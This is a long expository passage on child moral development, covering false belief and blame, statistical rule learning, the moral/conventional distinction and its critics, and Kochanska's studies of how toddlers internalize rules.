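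To excuse the boy, a child had to assume that he would have left the bag alone if he had known about the cupcake. *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children* (Ochoa, Rodini and Moses, 2022) removed that difficulty by stating the intentions outright. In one story, Bobby wants to please Jacob by giving him a container with a kitten inside, but the kitten changes places with a skunk while Bobby is away. In another version, Bobby wants to upset Jacob with the skunk but gives him the kitten by mistake. Five-year-olds who understood Bobby's mistake judged him by what he had meant to do. Four-year-olds who understood it did so only when the researchers simplified the story to include just one box. Even then, neither age group took his intention into account when deciding whether he should get a treat, a time-out or nothing, though adults did so easily.

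In their explanations, the children who didn't understand the false belief often mentioned Bobby's intentions but got them wrong. They seem to have thought that he knew about the skunk and concluded that he was being mean, which is a reasonable moral inference from a mistaken idea of what he knew. Such a child may already hold the value that people shouldn't hurt each other on purpose, but apply it unfairly because her concept of belief isn't developed enough yet.

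Young children find it harder to excuse mistakes based on false beliefs than plain accidents. Proft and Rakoczy (2018), in *The ontogeny of intent-based normative judgments*, told children about Grandma's flowers, which die if they get the blue fertilizer. One girl pours it on them deliberately. Another trips and knocks it off the shelf, and a third uses a yellow box, not knowing it has blue fertilizer inside. Five-year-olds excused the girl who tripped, but didn't reliably distinguish the girl with the wrong box from the one who killed the flowers on purpose. Proft and Rakoczy think the third case is harder because the child has to infer from the girl's false belief that she didn't intend the outcome, and then infer from this that she deserves less blame.

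To test the idea, they asked another group of five-year-olds whether the girl had done it intentionally, corrected any who got it wrong, and then asked how bad she was. These children excused the mistake about as readily as the accident. Although the correction supplied part of the reasoning, the result shows that five-year-olds accept a false belief as an excuse once somebody points it out. *Five-year-old children value reasons in apologies for belief-based accidents* reports that five-year-olds, but not four-year-olds, also recognized that explaining matters more after a mistaken belief than after other accidents. They often justified preferring a culprit by citing her reason, such as "She thought it was hers", which combines belief and ownership.

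Smetana et al. (2012) followed preschoolers over two six-month intervals and found that children's moral judgments and their understanding of other minds influenced each other. Children who thought moral offenses were wrong whatever an authority said understood minds better six months later. Perhaps quarrels about who did what, and whether they meant to, give children a reason to think about other people's beliefs.

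### Deaf children who learn to sign late

If understanding beliefs makes children fairer, children who acquire that understanding late should go on blaming people for honest mistakes. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign offer a natural test. They often struggle to learn spoken language, and may have little access to any language for years. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that their understanding of false beliefs is delayed by a similar amount, even in tests that require hardly any language. Their difficulty therefore can't just be in following the question.

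A more extreme case is adult homesigners, deaf people who have never had access to an established language and communicate with gestures of their own. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that they could take another person's visual perspective and passed a test about a photograph that no longer matched the scene, but did not understand false beliefs despite a lifetime of watching other people. There is also some evidence from brain scans. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children*, which included 12 children whose first contact with American Sign Language came as late as age seven, found that a brain region involved in thinking about minds responded to stories much as it does in younger children.

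The link with language is less clear for more advanced skills. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing ones on tests of sarcasm and double bluffs, and when they had learned to sign made no detectable difference. But very few of them had signed from birth, and the tests were probably in writing, which could have put them at a disadvantage.

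These findings all concern how deaf people understand minds, so they don't establish how a late-signing child would judge the boy who threw away the cupcake. If the theory is right, she should be harsher than other children her age on someone who acts on a false belief, but no harsher on someone who trips. Even that result would be hard to interpret, because a child without a shared language also misses years of explanations, excuses and apologies, and it wouldn't mean that she cared less about other people.

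*Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* reports a similar pattern in adolescents living in institutions, who judged accidental harm to be worse than attempted harm, while a comparison group judged the opposite. The institutionalized adolescents also understood other minds less well, and this was associated with their harsher judgments of accidents. But life in an institution differs from life outside one in many other ways, so we can't attribute the result to their weaker understanding of other minds alone.

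### Working out what a rule forbids

A child with all these concepts still has to find out what the rules are, and parents rarely state a rule in full. They say "Don't!" when she throws a block, and leave her to work out whether they object to throwing blocks, throwing anything, or making noise indoors. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that learners solve this problem with a kind of statistical inference that also helps explain how people learn words.

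Under the *size principle*, if two rules both fit the violations a child has seen, the rule that forbids fewer kinds of act is the better guess, and each new example that fits both rules strengthens that guess. For example, a friend might secretly pick either a four-sided or an eight-sided die, roll it three times and call out 3, 1 and 4. Both dice could produce those numbers, but the eight-sided one would probably have produced a number above 4 by now, so the four-sided die is the better guess.

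For rules, the calculation assumes that violations come at random from the kinds of act that the rule forbids. The probability of seeing a particular series of *n* violations is then

P(*n* violations | rule) = (1 ÷ number of kinds of act the rule forbids)ⁿ

Suppose a girl's parents object when someone throws a block, a cup and a shoe. They might have a rule against throwing hard things, which forbids throwing blocks, cups, shoes and stones. Or they might have a rule against throwing anything, which also forbids throwing pillows, balls, socks and paper. The probabilities are

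- 4 kinds of act: (1/4)³ = 1/64
- 8 kinds of act: (1/8)³ = 1/512

so the evidence favors the narrower rule by 8 to 1. After one violation it would have been 2 to 1, and after ten it would be 1,024 to 1. What the girl expected beforehand matters too. If she had thought the broader rule twice as likely at the start, she should now favor the narrower one by 4 to 1. And if her parents object even once to a flying pillow, she has to give up the narrower rule altogether.

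Nichols and colleagues use this to explain why people often distinguish between doing something and allowing it. A rule against breaking cups is narrower than a rule against letting cups get broken, which would also forbid standing by while one rolls off a table. If a child hears only about people who broke things themselves, she should infer the narrower rule. Other researchers have explained such distinctions by emotional reactions, or by an innate moral grammar like the innate grammar Noam Chomsky proposed for language. Nichols and colleagues think ordinary learning may be enough. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir similarly argue that people need no inborn tribal bias to learn rules that apply only to one group.

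*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) describes experiments by Nichols and colleagues in which participants saw sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and had to work out what it covered. After a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome, they inferred that the rule prohibited causing that outcome but not allowing it. The size principle cannot easily explain this, since one example favors a rule half the size of another by only 2 to 1. People must already have expected the rule to be about actions. That expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it from the rules they have met, most of which concern what people do.

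There are reasons to doubt that children learn rules this way. People can reach the same conclusion as the formula without computing anything like it. A child who avoided applying a rule beyond the cases she had seen would also end up with narrow rules. To tell the difference, researchers would have to check whether her confidence grows with each example by roughly the amount the formula predicts.

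The assumption that the examples are random is also questionable, because parents react to whatever the child does. If she never throws pillows, they will never object to that, whichever rule they have in mind. The three objections are then equally likely under both rules, and the 8 to 1 advantage disappears.

Nativists can add that real moral rules are much more complicated than a ban on throwing things. They have exceptions for self-defense and honest mistakes, and they cover carelessness as well as malice. The size principle can help a learner choose between candidate rules only if she can already think of them. A child without a concept of false belief can't consider the rule "Don't take other people's things, unless you thought they were yours," however many examples she sees.

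### The happy victimizer

Young children can know a rule and still expect someone who breaks it to feel good. A four-year-old who hears about a boy stealing another child's candy will typically say that stealing is wrong, but she is also likely to say that the boy feels good because he has the candy.

Psychologists call this mismatch between children's grasp of moral rules and the emotions they expect in wrongdoers the *happy victimizer* phenomenon. Krettenauer, Malti and Sokol (2008) review the research in *The Development of Moral Emotion Expectancies and the Happy Victimizer Phenomenon*. Most five-year-olds show the pattern but most seven-year-olds don't, according to Sokol's thesis, *Children's conceptions of agency and morality*. Jambon et al. (2021), in *A Longitudinal Investigation of the Happy Victimizer Tendency in Childhood*, repeatedly asked the same children how they themselves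 would feel after imaginary acts of aggression. At age four, most expected to feel good, and this became less common up to age six.

A common explanation, which Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko describe, is that these children lack moral motivation, so they know the rule without caring about it. If so, moral knowledge comes before moral concern. But this fits poorly with evidence that two-year-olds comfort people in distress and that children show guilt over their own misbehavior by their third birthday.

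The children may instead be bad at predicting emotions. In research that Ochoa and colleagues cite, four- and five-year-olds heard a story, unrelated to morality, about a character who wrongly believed that a container held his favorite food. They understood what he believed, but still predicted that he would be sad when he saw the container. Children didn't get this right until about six, around when the happy victimizer pattern fades. A child who thinks of happiness as getting what you want will expect a successful thief to be happy.

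The results from Jambon et al. give some support to both explanations. At age four, children whose caregivers rated them as more sympathetic were less likely to expect to feel good, which suggests that caring about others makes a difference. Children with better inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an immediate response, changed their expectations faster. They may have found it easier to shift their attention from the prize to the victim. These are correlations, though, and the families were unusually well educated.

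Even if the four-year-olds do care about the victim, their answers suggest that many of them don't expect to feel bad after stealing, and that expectation is one of the things that could stop a child from stealing when nobody is watching. But their answer about the thief may be correct. The pattern doesn't entirely disappear with age, and an adult who says that a successful thief is probably pleased with himself may be drawing on knowledge of how thieves feel.

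## How children tell moral rules from conventions

When a four-year-old says that stealing is wrong, she might mean only that adults forbid it. Piaget and Kohlberg thought that children her age could mean little else. In the 1970s, Elliot Turiel devised an interview to test this, known as the *moral/conventional task*. A researcher asks the child whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it or if it happened elsewhere.

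### Four questions about hitting and pajamas

Suppose a child hears two short stories, one about a boy who hits another child for no reason and one about a boy who comes to school in his pajamas.

The researcher first asks whether each boy did something wrong. Most children say that both did, which shows that they think each boy broke a rule but not whether they see the two rules differently.

Then the researcher asks, "What if the teacher said it was okay?" Children typically answer that hitting would still be wrong but that wearing pajamas would be fine. Turiel took this question from philosophers such as Alan Gewirth, who argued that institutions cannot release people from a moral obligation.

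The researcher also asks about other places, such as a school in another country. Most children say that hitting is wrong there too, but that whether children can wear pajamas depends on the school. Turiel borrowed this idea from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that moral rules must be universal.

Finally, the child explains why the act is wrong. Children say that hitting is wrong because it hurts, and that wearing pajamas is wrong because there is a rule against it, because nobody else wears them, or because the boy will get into trouble.

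Researchers classify a child's judgment as moral if she thinks the act would still be wrong with permission and in other places, and as conventional if she thinks it wouldn't. Turiel predicted that the judgments classified as moral would concern harm, justice or rights, and researchers could check this against the children's explanations.

Studies from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s overwhelmingly supported his view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. Most children gave different answers about the two kinds of rule by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. Researchers found the same pattern in several countries and religions, in autistic children, and in children who had suffered abuse or neglect. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reports that more than 100 studies have shown that preschoolers can make moral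 judgments.

One of the earliest studies, *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1976), examined 98 incidents of misbehavior among children aged three to five in preschools around Santa Cruz, California. One researcher recorded what happened while another asked a child who had seen it whether the act would be wrong without a rule against it. An adult judge, who didn't know what the study was testing, later sorted the incidents by whether somebody had suffered an injury, a loss or a similar injustice. Children were interviewed about 46 of the incidents, and their answers matched the judge's sorting in 43, compared with about 23 expected from guessing.

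At age four, the distinction may be more fragile than older studies suggest. Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, showed American four-year-olds short videos of harmful acts, such as hitting and hair pulling, and of conventional offenses, such as wearing pajamas to school. The children rated the harmful acts as worse. But when 30 of them judged whether the acts would be okay if the teacher allowed them, they said "not okay" 70 percent of the time for harmful acts and 64 percent of the time for conventional ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier study had found the same thing at this age. The children answered this question only about acts they had already called bad, which may have left out those who didn't mind pajamas in the first place. However, researchers in the older studies also asked about acts that children thought were wrong, and most of those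 children said pajamas were okay if the teacher allowed them.

Children may also tell moral rules from conventions partly by how serious the offenses seem. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported that children stopped separating the two kinds of rule when the conventional offenses seemed as serious to them as the moral ones.

### Where the difference comes from

Turiel thinks that children work out the distinction from what they see. In his example, a boy at nursery school pushes another child off a swing and hits him. A girl who is watching connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself, and considers whether the boy had a good reason. She then imagines what would have happened if he hadn't done it, prefers that outcome, and concludes without being told that people shouldn't hit each other. But a boy who wears pajamas to nursery school doesn't hurt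 anyone, so she has to learn about dress codes from other people.

The Santa Cruz observations fit this quite well. When one child wronged another, only a child reacted in 62.5 percent of cases, and both a child and an adult reacted in another 20 percent. These figures leave out one school where the teachers never reacted to such incidents. The child who reacted was almost always the victim, often crying or shouting. When a child broke a convention, only adults reacted in 46 of the 50 incidents, mostly with commands or requests. Adults reacted about equally strongly to both kinds of offense, so children couldn't have learned the difference from how angry the teacher got. But they could have learned it from what the teacher talked about, because adults who responded to a moral offense usually explained the injury or encouraged the victim to say how he felt.

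Turiel's account doesn't explain why the child prefers the outcome in which nobody gets hurt, or how she gets from "that would be better" to "people shouldn't do that." A drive such as distress at another's cry might explain the preference, but it wouldn't explain why she judges that people shouldn't do it.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols, who with his colleagues applied the size principle to moral rules, thinks emotion explains how children tell moral rules from conventions. In his view, children learn both kinds of rule from other people, but some rules forbid things that upset people anyway, such as making someone suffer, and the emotion makes those rules seem independent of authority. If he is right, a rule that has nothing to do with harm should also seem moral when breaking it causes a strong enough feeling.

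Nichols tested this with disgust. In one story, a man named Bill spits into his glass of water at a dinner party, then drinks it. Nichols asked people whether this would be okay if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink. People judged Bill much as they judged a child who hits another, and not as they judged a child in pajamas, but they justified their answers by saying that spitting was disgusting. In a second experiment, people who were less sensitive to disgust were more likely to say that the hosts' permission would make it okay.

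Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the spitting experiment in 2009 and also asked whether Bill's behavior had negatively affected anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71 percent said that it had affected the other guests, and these people were more likely to say that he shouldn't spit even with the hosts' permission. Presumably Bill affected the guests by disgusting them, so disgust still matters, but as something he inflicts on other people. Royzman and colleagues also suspected that reading about Bill had influenced people's answers to Nichols's questionnaire on disgust. When they gave people the questionnaire two weeks before the story, only ratings of harm predicted whether people thought the act would be wrong everywhere, and sensitivity to disgust no longer did. This is a serious problem for Nichols, though people who already feel that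 spitting is wrong may decide afterwards that it harmed someone.

Royzman and colleagues suggest that people are born ready to treat rules about harming others as special. They compare this readiness to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not harm a human even if another human orders it to. Children would still learn the particular rules from the people around them. But the experiments don't show where the special treatment of harm comes from, and they fit Turiel's account about as well. Turiel's school denies that the distinction is inborn. In *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education* (2009), Nucci and Turiel complain that critics call them nativists merely because children draw the distinction so early, even though children have a great deal of social experience in their first few years.

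Some evidence suggests that emotion is involved from about the age when children begin to draw the distinction. In *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020) measured the pupil size of three-year-olds, four-year-olds and students as they watched a woman start to destroy a drawing or a clay sculpture. In one version, the object belonged to a second woman sitting next to her. In the other, it belonged to nobody, but she broke the rules of a game by using her hands instead of a tool. At every age, pupils reacted differently to the two offenses, and people looked longer at the second woman when the object was hers. The researchers measured pupils at slightly different moments in the two versions, so the looking times allow a fairer comparison.

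This doesn't show whether the emotion causes the judgment or results from it, and both Turiel's school and Nichols expect emotion to play a part. But the closing scene was the same in both versions, and the second woman never showed any reaction. She was a victim because the drawing was hers, so the children needed the concept of ownership to respond as they did.

### Wrong without a victim

If morality is about harm, justice and rights, people shouldn't treat acts that involve none of them as moral matters. In the 1980s, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues looked for exceptions by comparing Hindus who lived around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with Christians and Jews in a middle-class part of Chicago. Both groups thought it was morally wrong to kick a sleeping dog. The Americans saw nothing wrong with a son having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his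 father's death, or with a widow eating fish two or three times a week, but the Indians considered both serious offenses and didn't treat them as matters of convention.

Turiel and his colleagues replied that the two groups disagreed about facts. Shweder himself had reported that people in the community believed the father's soul would not receive salvation if the son ate chicken. They also believed that eating fish would arouse the widow and might lead her to have sex, which would offend her dead husband's spirit and cause great suffering. People with these beliefs would think that the son and the widow harm someone by eating these foods.

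Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) told people stories about acts designed to be harmless, and asked whether anyone got hurt. In one story, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. People in Recife, a poor city in northeastern Brazil, were more likely to treat such acts as moral offenses than people in Philadelphia, and people in Porto Alegre, a wealthier Brazilian city, fell in between. Social class made a much bigger difference than location, and in all three cities poorer people were more likely to see the acts as moral offenses.

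However, instead of using Turiel's questions, Haidt and his colleagues asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether the act would be wrong in a country where it was customary. They never asked whether an authority could permit the act. Turiel's school doesn't count punishment as a sign of a moral judgment, since people also punish breaches of convention.

Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin later offered another explanation for the class difference. Imagining a world with different customs takes some effort, and they suggested that poverty impairs the reflective thinking this requires. People who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. But the researchers never compared richer and poorer participants, so the link to poverty is speculation.

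Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues, working in Mongolia and China, avoided the main weaknesses of Haidt's study by keeping close to Turiel's questions and also asking whether anyone was harmed. Their stories included eating a pet dog that had been run over, cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple. Participants gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they considered harmless. These are only two studies, but they are the best evidence that the moral pattern isn't limited to harm.

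Turiel had found something similar in a 1991 study of high school and college students in the United States. A substantial number said that incest would be wrong in any country, even if the law allowed it, but they appealed to nature, religion or custom rather than harm. Turiel and his colleagues chose not to call these judgments moral, and kept the word for judgments about clear cases of harm, unfairness or violated rights. They can define the word this way, but then it is true by definition that moral judgments are about harm, unfairness or rights.

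### Harm with permission

Another way to challenge Turiel is to look for harmful acts that people excuse. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, pointed out that nearly all the harmful acts in earlier studies were things children do to each other, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They surveyed 1,635 adults online about a wider range of harms. Each person read two versions of one story.

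In one story, a ship's officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on watch. Only about 10 percent of people thought this was okay on a modern ship, but about half thought it was okay 300 years ago, when it was common practice. Other stories varied whether a law or an authority prohibited the act:

| Harmful act | Okay if not prohibited | Okay if prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| A sergeant abuses commandos in a mock interrogation | 58% | 9% |
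| One child hits another | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanks a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| An officer whips a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Someone abuses a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| One child pulls another's hair | 14% | 4% |

In four of these six stories, most people condemned the act even when nobody had prohibited it. But if rules about harm don't depend on authority, the two columns should be nearly the same. For hitting, 52 percent accepted the act when there was no rule against it. At most 14 percent could have accepted it in both versions, so at least 38 percent changed their answer. This is a problem for that idea, because hitting is the standard example of a moral offense. In most of the stories, the order of the two versions also affected people's answers, and Kelly and colleagues couldn't explain why.

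Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza replied that people give moral answers when they think a harmful act is also unjust or violates somebody's rights, and that harm alone isn't enough. Someone might think, for instance, that commandos accept rough treatment when they sign up, and object to the sergeant only because he disobeyed orders. When Sousa and his colleagues repeated part of the survey, 16 percent of people condemned the modern whipping but accepted the old one, down from 41 percent in the original survey. The results for the commandos were identical.

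Stich, Fessler and Kelly, in *On the Morality of Harm*, answered that some rights depend on authority too. A 15-year-old in New Zealand had the right to a driver's license, but parliament could have taken that right away by raising the driving age. Sousa must therefore mean rights that no authority can cancel. But anyone who believes in such a right must, to be consistent, say that a teacher can't cancel it, whether or not the right has anything to do with harm. This argument seems correct, but it leaves open how a child comes to think that no authority can cancel certain rights.

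Rosas (2012) raises two other objections in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*. First, in four of the survey's nine stories, the victim is being punished for something, and people may reasonably think authorities get to decide about punishment. Second, a teacher's permission brings in another rule, about respecting the teacher's authority. A person who says hitting is "okay" at a school that allows it may only mean that it doesn't break the school's rules.

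The point about punishment is good, but it doesn't apply to the child who gets hit. The point about permission does, but it makes children's answers hard to explain. Researchers who use Turiel's task also ask children what would happen if the teacher allowed hitting. If that question confuses adults, it is strange that small children cope with it so well.

Rosas prefers to ask whether an authority has the right to change a moral rule, and cites interviews in which Nucci and Turiel asked religious children and teenagers this question. About 90 percent of the Orthodox Jews and fundamentalist Christians said it would be wrong even for God to change the rules against acts such as stealing or hurting people. They thought God could change the rules about religious observance, however. These answers strongly support Turiel, particularly because the children had grown up thinking of God as the highest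 authority.

Another critic suggested that people might have excused whipping in the story set 300 years ago because it was then the only way to keep a ship safe. In *Confounds in Moral/Conventional Studies* (2015), Quintelier and Fessler describe a version that avoids this problem. Both ships sail in the present, under a flag whose law allows whipping, and they differ only in whether the customary punishment is whipping or withholding food. People were still more likely to accept the whipping where it was customary.

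Quintelier and Fessler also think that Turiel's task treats the two kinds of rule unequally. If there is no rule against skipping grace before a snack, people have no reason left to object to it. But if a school has no rule against throwing water at other children, people may still assume that the victims haven't agreed to it and that the teachers would disapprove. Their answers about harm would then seem independent of convention only because the researcher had removed one convention and left others in place.

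The criticisms make it doubtful that rules divide neatly into two kinds. Custom and authority influence adults' judgments of harm, especially when the harm is a punishment or part of training. But adults rarely treat hurting an innocent person as merely a matter of local rules, and most of the evidence suggests young children don't either.

### Psychopaths and the task

Psychopaths usually know the rules of their society but break them without guilt or remorse. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of Turiel's task to ten psychopathic prisoners and ten others, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The other prisoners distinguished moral from conventional offenses as most adults do, but the psychopaths did not. *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* reports that later studies found the same failure to distinguish them in boys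 with callous-unemotional traits, a pattern of low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion.

*Psychopaths and blame* points out that the psychopaths in Blair's study tended to say that every offense would be wrong whatever an authority said. One might expect a person who sees all rules as arbitrary to make the opposite mistake and say that hitting is fine if the teacher allows it. A prisoner who wants to seem reformed also has an obvious reason to call every offense wrong. The answers therefore don't clearly support the conclusion, drawn by some philosophers, that psychopaths don't really understand what makes an act morally wrong, or Neil Levy's argument that we should excuse them from moral responsibility for that reason.

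Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues (2012) tested 109 offenders with a forced-choice version of the task, which made it harder to give answers just to look good. Offenders with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the rest. This is much better evidence than Blair's, because the sample was larger and the method dealt with the most obvious alternative explanation. A 2013 review of studies using this and other tests likewise concluded that any deficit in psychopaths' moral judgments must be subtle.

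If so, a person can sort moral rules from conventions correctly and still not care about the people the moral rules protect. A four-year-old's correct answers about hitting are therefore evidence that she has the concept of a rule that no teacher can cancel, but not that she will follow the rule against hitting.

### Learning what counts as harm

Much of the argument between Turiel and his critics is about what people consider harmful. The mourning son in Bhubaneswar and a child in a California preschool might both hold the value "Don't make other people suffer." The son can apply it to eating chicken because his world model includes his father's soul, which he believes the meal could harm. An inborn response to harm couldn't lead him to this judgment on its own, because his dead father shows no signs of distress, such as crying.

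The four-year-olds in Yucel's 2026 study thought taking more chalk than another child was about as bad as wearing pajamas to school, and much less bad than hitting. They thought so even when both children had worked equally hard to carry the chalk outside. In an earlier experiment, however, children judged unfairness more harshly when the researchers drew attention to how it hurt the other child.

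Nucci and Turiel asked children and teenagers about someone who sees a stranger on a bus drop a $10 bill without noticing. Eight-year-olds usually said that keeping the money was stealing. More than half of the 14-year-olds thought that the finder had a right to it, and one of them explained that the bill was "in nowhere land." By 16 or 17, most again thought that keeping it was wrong. The 14-year-olds still believed that theft was wrong but were unsure whether this was theft. Nearly all of them would have returned the money to a passenger with a disability.

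Values unrelated to harm also depend on concepts. A person must know what a nation is, and that the national flag stands for one, to be outraged that somebody cleaned a toilet with it.

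## How a caregiver's rule becomes the child's own

A child can know that a rule is serious and still break it when nobody is watching, so psychologists who study internalization have to find out what children do when they are alone. Much of their evidence comes from Grazyna Kochanska's laboratory at the University of Iowa, where researchers have spent three decades observing families in the same situation. A mother and her toddler enter a comfortable living room with a low shelf of attractive toys, and the mother tells the child not to touch them.

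### From the first "no" to an empty room

Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, followed 108 children, observing them in this scene at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. The mother explained the rule when they came in and enforced it while they had a snack, played and opened a gift. The shelf was within easy reach throughout.

Some children stopped touching the toys when told, but soon went back to the shelf unless their mothers kept reminding them. Kochanska calls this *situational compliance*. Other children looked at the toys and turned away on their own, or said something like "no touch." This is *committed compliance*, in which a child willingly follows a parent's request and keeps following it without reminders.

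The researchers also studied how children respond when a parent asks them to do something boring. After a play session in another room left toys all over the floor, the mother asked the child to put them away. Children who showed committed compliance moved from pile to pile without prompting, and some beamed or clapped when a toy went into the basket. Those who showed situational compliance worked half-heartedly, or began playing again whenever their mothers stopped reminding them.

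Observers scored the children's behavior in 30-second segments. At the shelf, they counted only the times when the child was paying attention to the toys. The average shares were:

| | 14 months | 22 months | 33 months | 45 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf, committed | 40% | 78% | 90% | 85% |
| Shelf, situational | 9% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| Cleanup, committed | 14% | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| Cleanup, situational | 14% | 27% | 31% | 32% |

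In most of the remaining segments, the child didn't comply. Prohibitions were clearly easier to follow than chores, though the scoring probably exaggerates the gap. To count as committed, a child only had to look at the shelf without reaching for it, which is less demanding than tidying up eagerly.

Near the end of the visit, the mother repeated the prohibition, gave the child a dull sorting task and went into the next room. A minute later a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three of the forbidden toys for a minute and left. The child then had another six minutes alone with the shelf. At the 33- and 45-month visits, the mother also asked the child to spend five minutes finishing the cleanup alone.

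### What the eager children did alone

Children who had shown more committed compliance with their mothers also followed the rules better when alone. At 45 months, committed compliance during the joint cleanup correlated at .44 with eager tidying alone, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Committed compliance at the shelf at 22 months correlated at .36 with leaving the toys untouched at 33 months. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of .36 means that about 62 of every 100 children in the top half for committed compliance would also be in the top half for restraint 11 months later, compared with 50 by chance. Situational compliance never predicted better behavior when children were alone, and at the shelf it predicted slightly worse behavior.

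An earlier Iowa study found the same thing. Kochanska, Aksan and Koenig (1995), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, saw 99 children at 26 to 41 months and again at 43 to 56 months. Committed compliance at the first visit predicted internalization at the second, but situational compliance did not.

Mothers who used more force had children who showed less eagerness and less good behavior. But in the 2001 study, the links between the two remained when Kochanska and colleagues held the mother's use of force constant, so gentle mothering does not fully explain them.

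Self-restraint is a more worrying explanation. The children also took tests of *effortful control*, the ability to hold back the easiest response and do something else, such as leaving a candy on the tongue without chewing it. Those who did well showed more committed compliance at the shelf, with correlations mostly above .3. A child who is good at stopping herself would resist the toys whether or not her mother was there, even if she hadn't adopted the rule. The researchers didn't hold effortful control constant when they predicted what children did alone. However, effortful control was almost unrelated to committed compliance during cleanups at 33 and 45 months, and the link between cleaning up willingly with the mother and cleaning up alone was at least as strong as the link at the shelf. The cleanups are therefore better evidence that eager children take on the request as their own, although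 some children may have cleaned up in both situations because they enjoyed putting things in baskets.

After 14 months, children's commitment at the shelf was almost uncorrelated with their commitment during the cleanup. So the girl with the red truck could have internalized "Don't take other people's toys" well before "Give back what they leave behind." *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) describes early conscience as a coherent system that is fairly stable over time. But in the analysis it cites, what the tests had in common explained less than half of the variation in any one of them.

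A child who leaves the toys alone may not do so for the reason her mother hopes. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui*, a 2026 paper on a traditional Chinese text for teaching children their duties, borrows distinctions from self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation. A child may obey to avoid punishment, to avoid feeling ashamed or unworthy, or because she understands the reason for the rule. A child who feared punishment would leave the toys alone, as children with the other two motives would, if she expected her mother, who was only next door, to find out.

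### Three paths from a good relationship

Kochanska thinks that committed compliance grows out of what she calls a *mutually responsive orientation*, a relationship in which parent and child cooperate, respond to each other and enjoy each other's company. To measure it, observers watch the pair for at least an hour and a half during activities such as preparing a snack or playing. According to *Assessing the parent–infant relationship*, the observers rate the pair from 1 to 5 on 17 items covering shared routines, communication, cooperation and mood.

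Such a relationship could lead to a conscience in at least three ways. The child might enjoy being with her mother and so be more willing to accept her rules. She might develop the habit of committed compliance. Or her mother might have less need to use force, which could otherwise make the child resentful. Kochanska, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Pathways to conscience*, tested all three. They observed the relationship at 9, 14 and 22 months, the three possible links at 33 months, and the child's conscience at 45 and 56 months.

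The answer depended on which part of conscience the researchers measured. Enjoyment and committed compliance both helped explain why children from responsive relationships behaved better, but only enjoyment helped explain their moral reasoning. Neither these two factors nor the mother's lower use of force explained the children's guilt, which the early relationship predicted directly. The mother's lower use of force explained nothing further once the researchers accounted for enjoyment and committed compliance. Because they measured the relationship before the children's conscience, it is less likely that good behavior produced the warm relationship, but an easygoing temperament could still have contributed to both.

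To measure guilt, the Iowa researchers stage an accident. An experimenter shows the child a special object of her own and gets the child to promise to be careful with it. The rigged object then falls apart in the child's hands. The experimenter expresses mild regret and says nothing for a minute, while a camera records whether the child looks away, tenses up, confesses or apologizes. The experimenter then asks what happened, leaves briefly and returns with an intact copy to reassure the child.

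The experimenter is in the room for most of this, and the 2026 review *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* reports that young children's self-conscious emotions are stronger in front of an audience. Children start to care how they look to others between three and five, so a preschooler's distress may be partly embarrassment. Kochanska and Aksan don't try to separate guilt from shame at this age, because young children tend to show a mixture of unpleasant feelings.

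The effects of an early relationship may last for years. In *(Positive) power to the child*, Kochanska, Kim and Boldt (2015) followed 100 families until the children were 10. Toddlers who had felt secure with their parents at 25 months were more willing to go along with them between the ages of 3 and 5½. At age 10, the more willing children said they felt a stronger obligation to obey, and their parents reported fewer behavior problems. Their parents also treated them more warmly, which suggests that children help to create the relationships that influence them.

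### The moral self

A child who often follows rules willingly may come to see herself as someone who follows rules, and then act accordingly. *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization* (Kochanska, 2002) calls this view of oneself the *moral self*.

Researchers measure it with two puppets. *What accounts for multifinality of the pathways from family ecological adversity* (Kim, Herbert and Kochanska, 2025) describes a version with 31 pairs of statements. One puppet might say that it tries to hide things it breaks, and the other that it tells someone right away. The child points to the puppet that is more like her.

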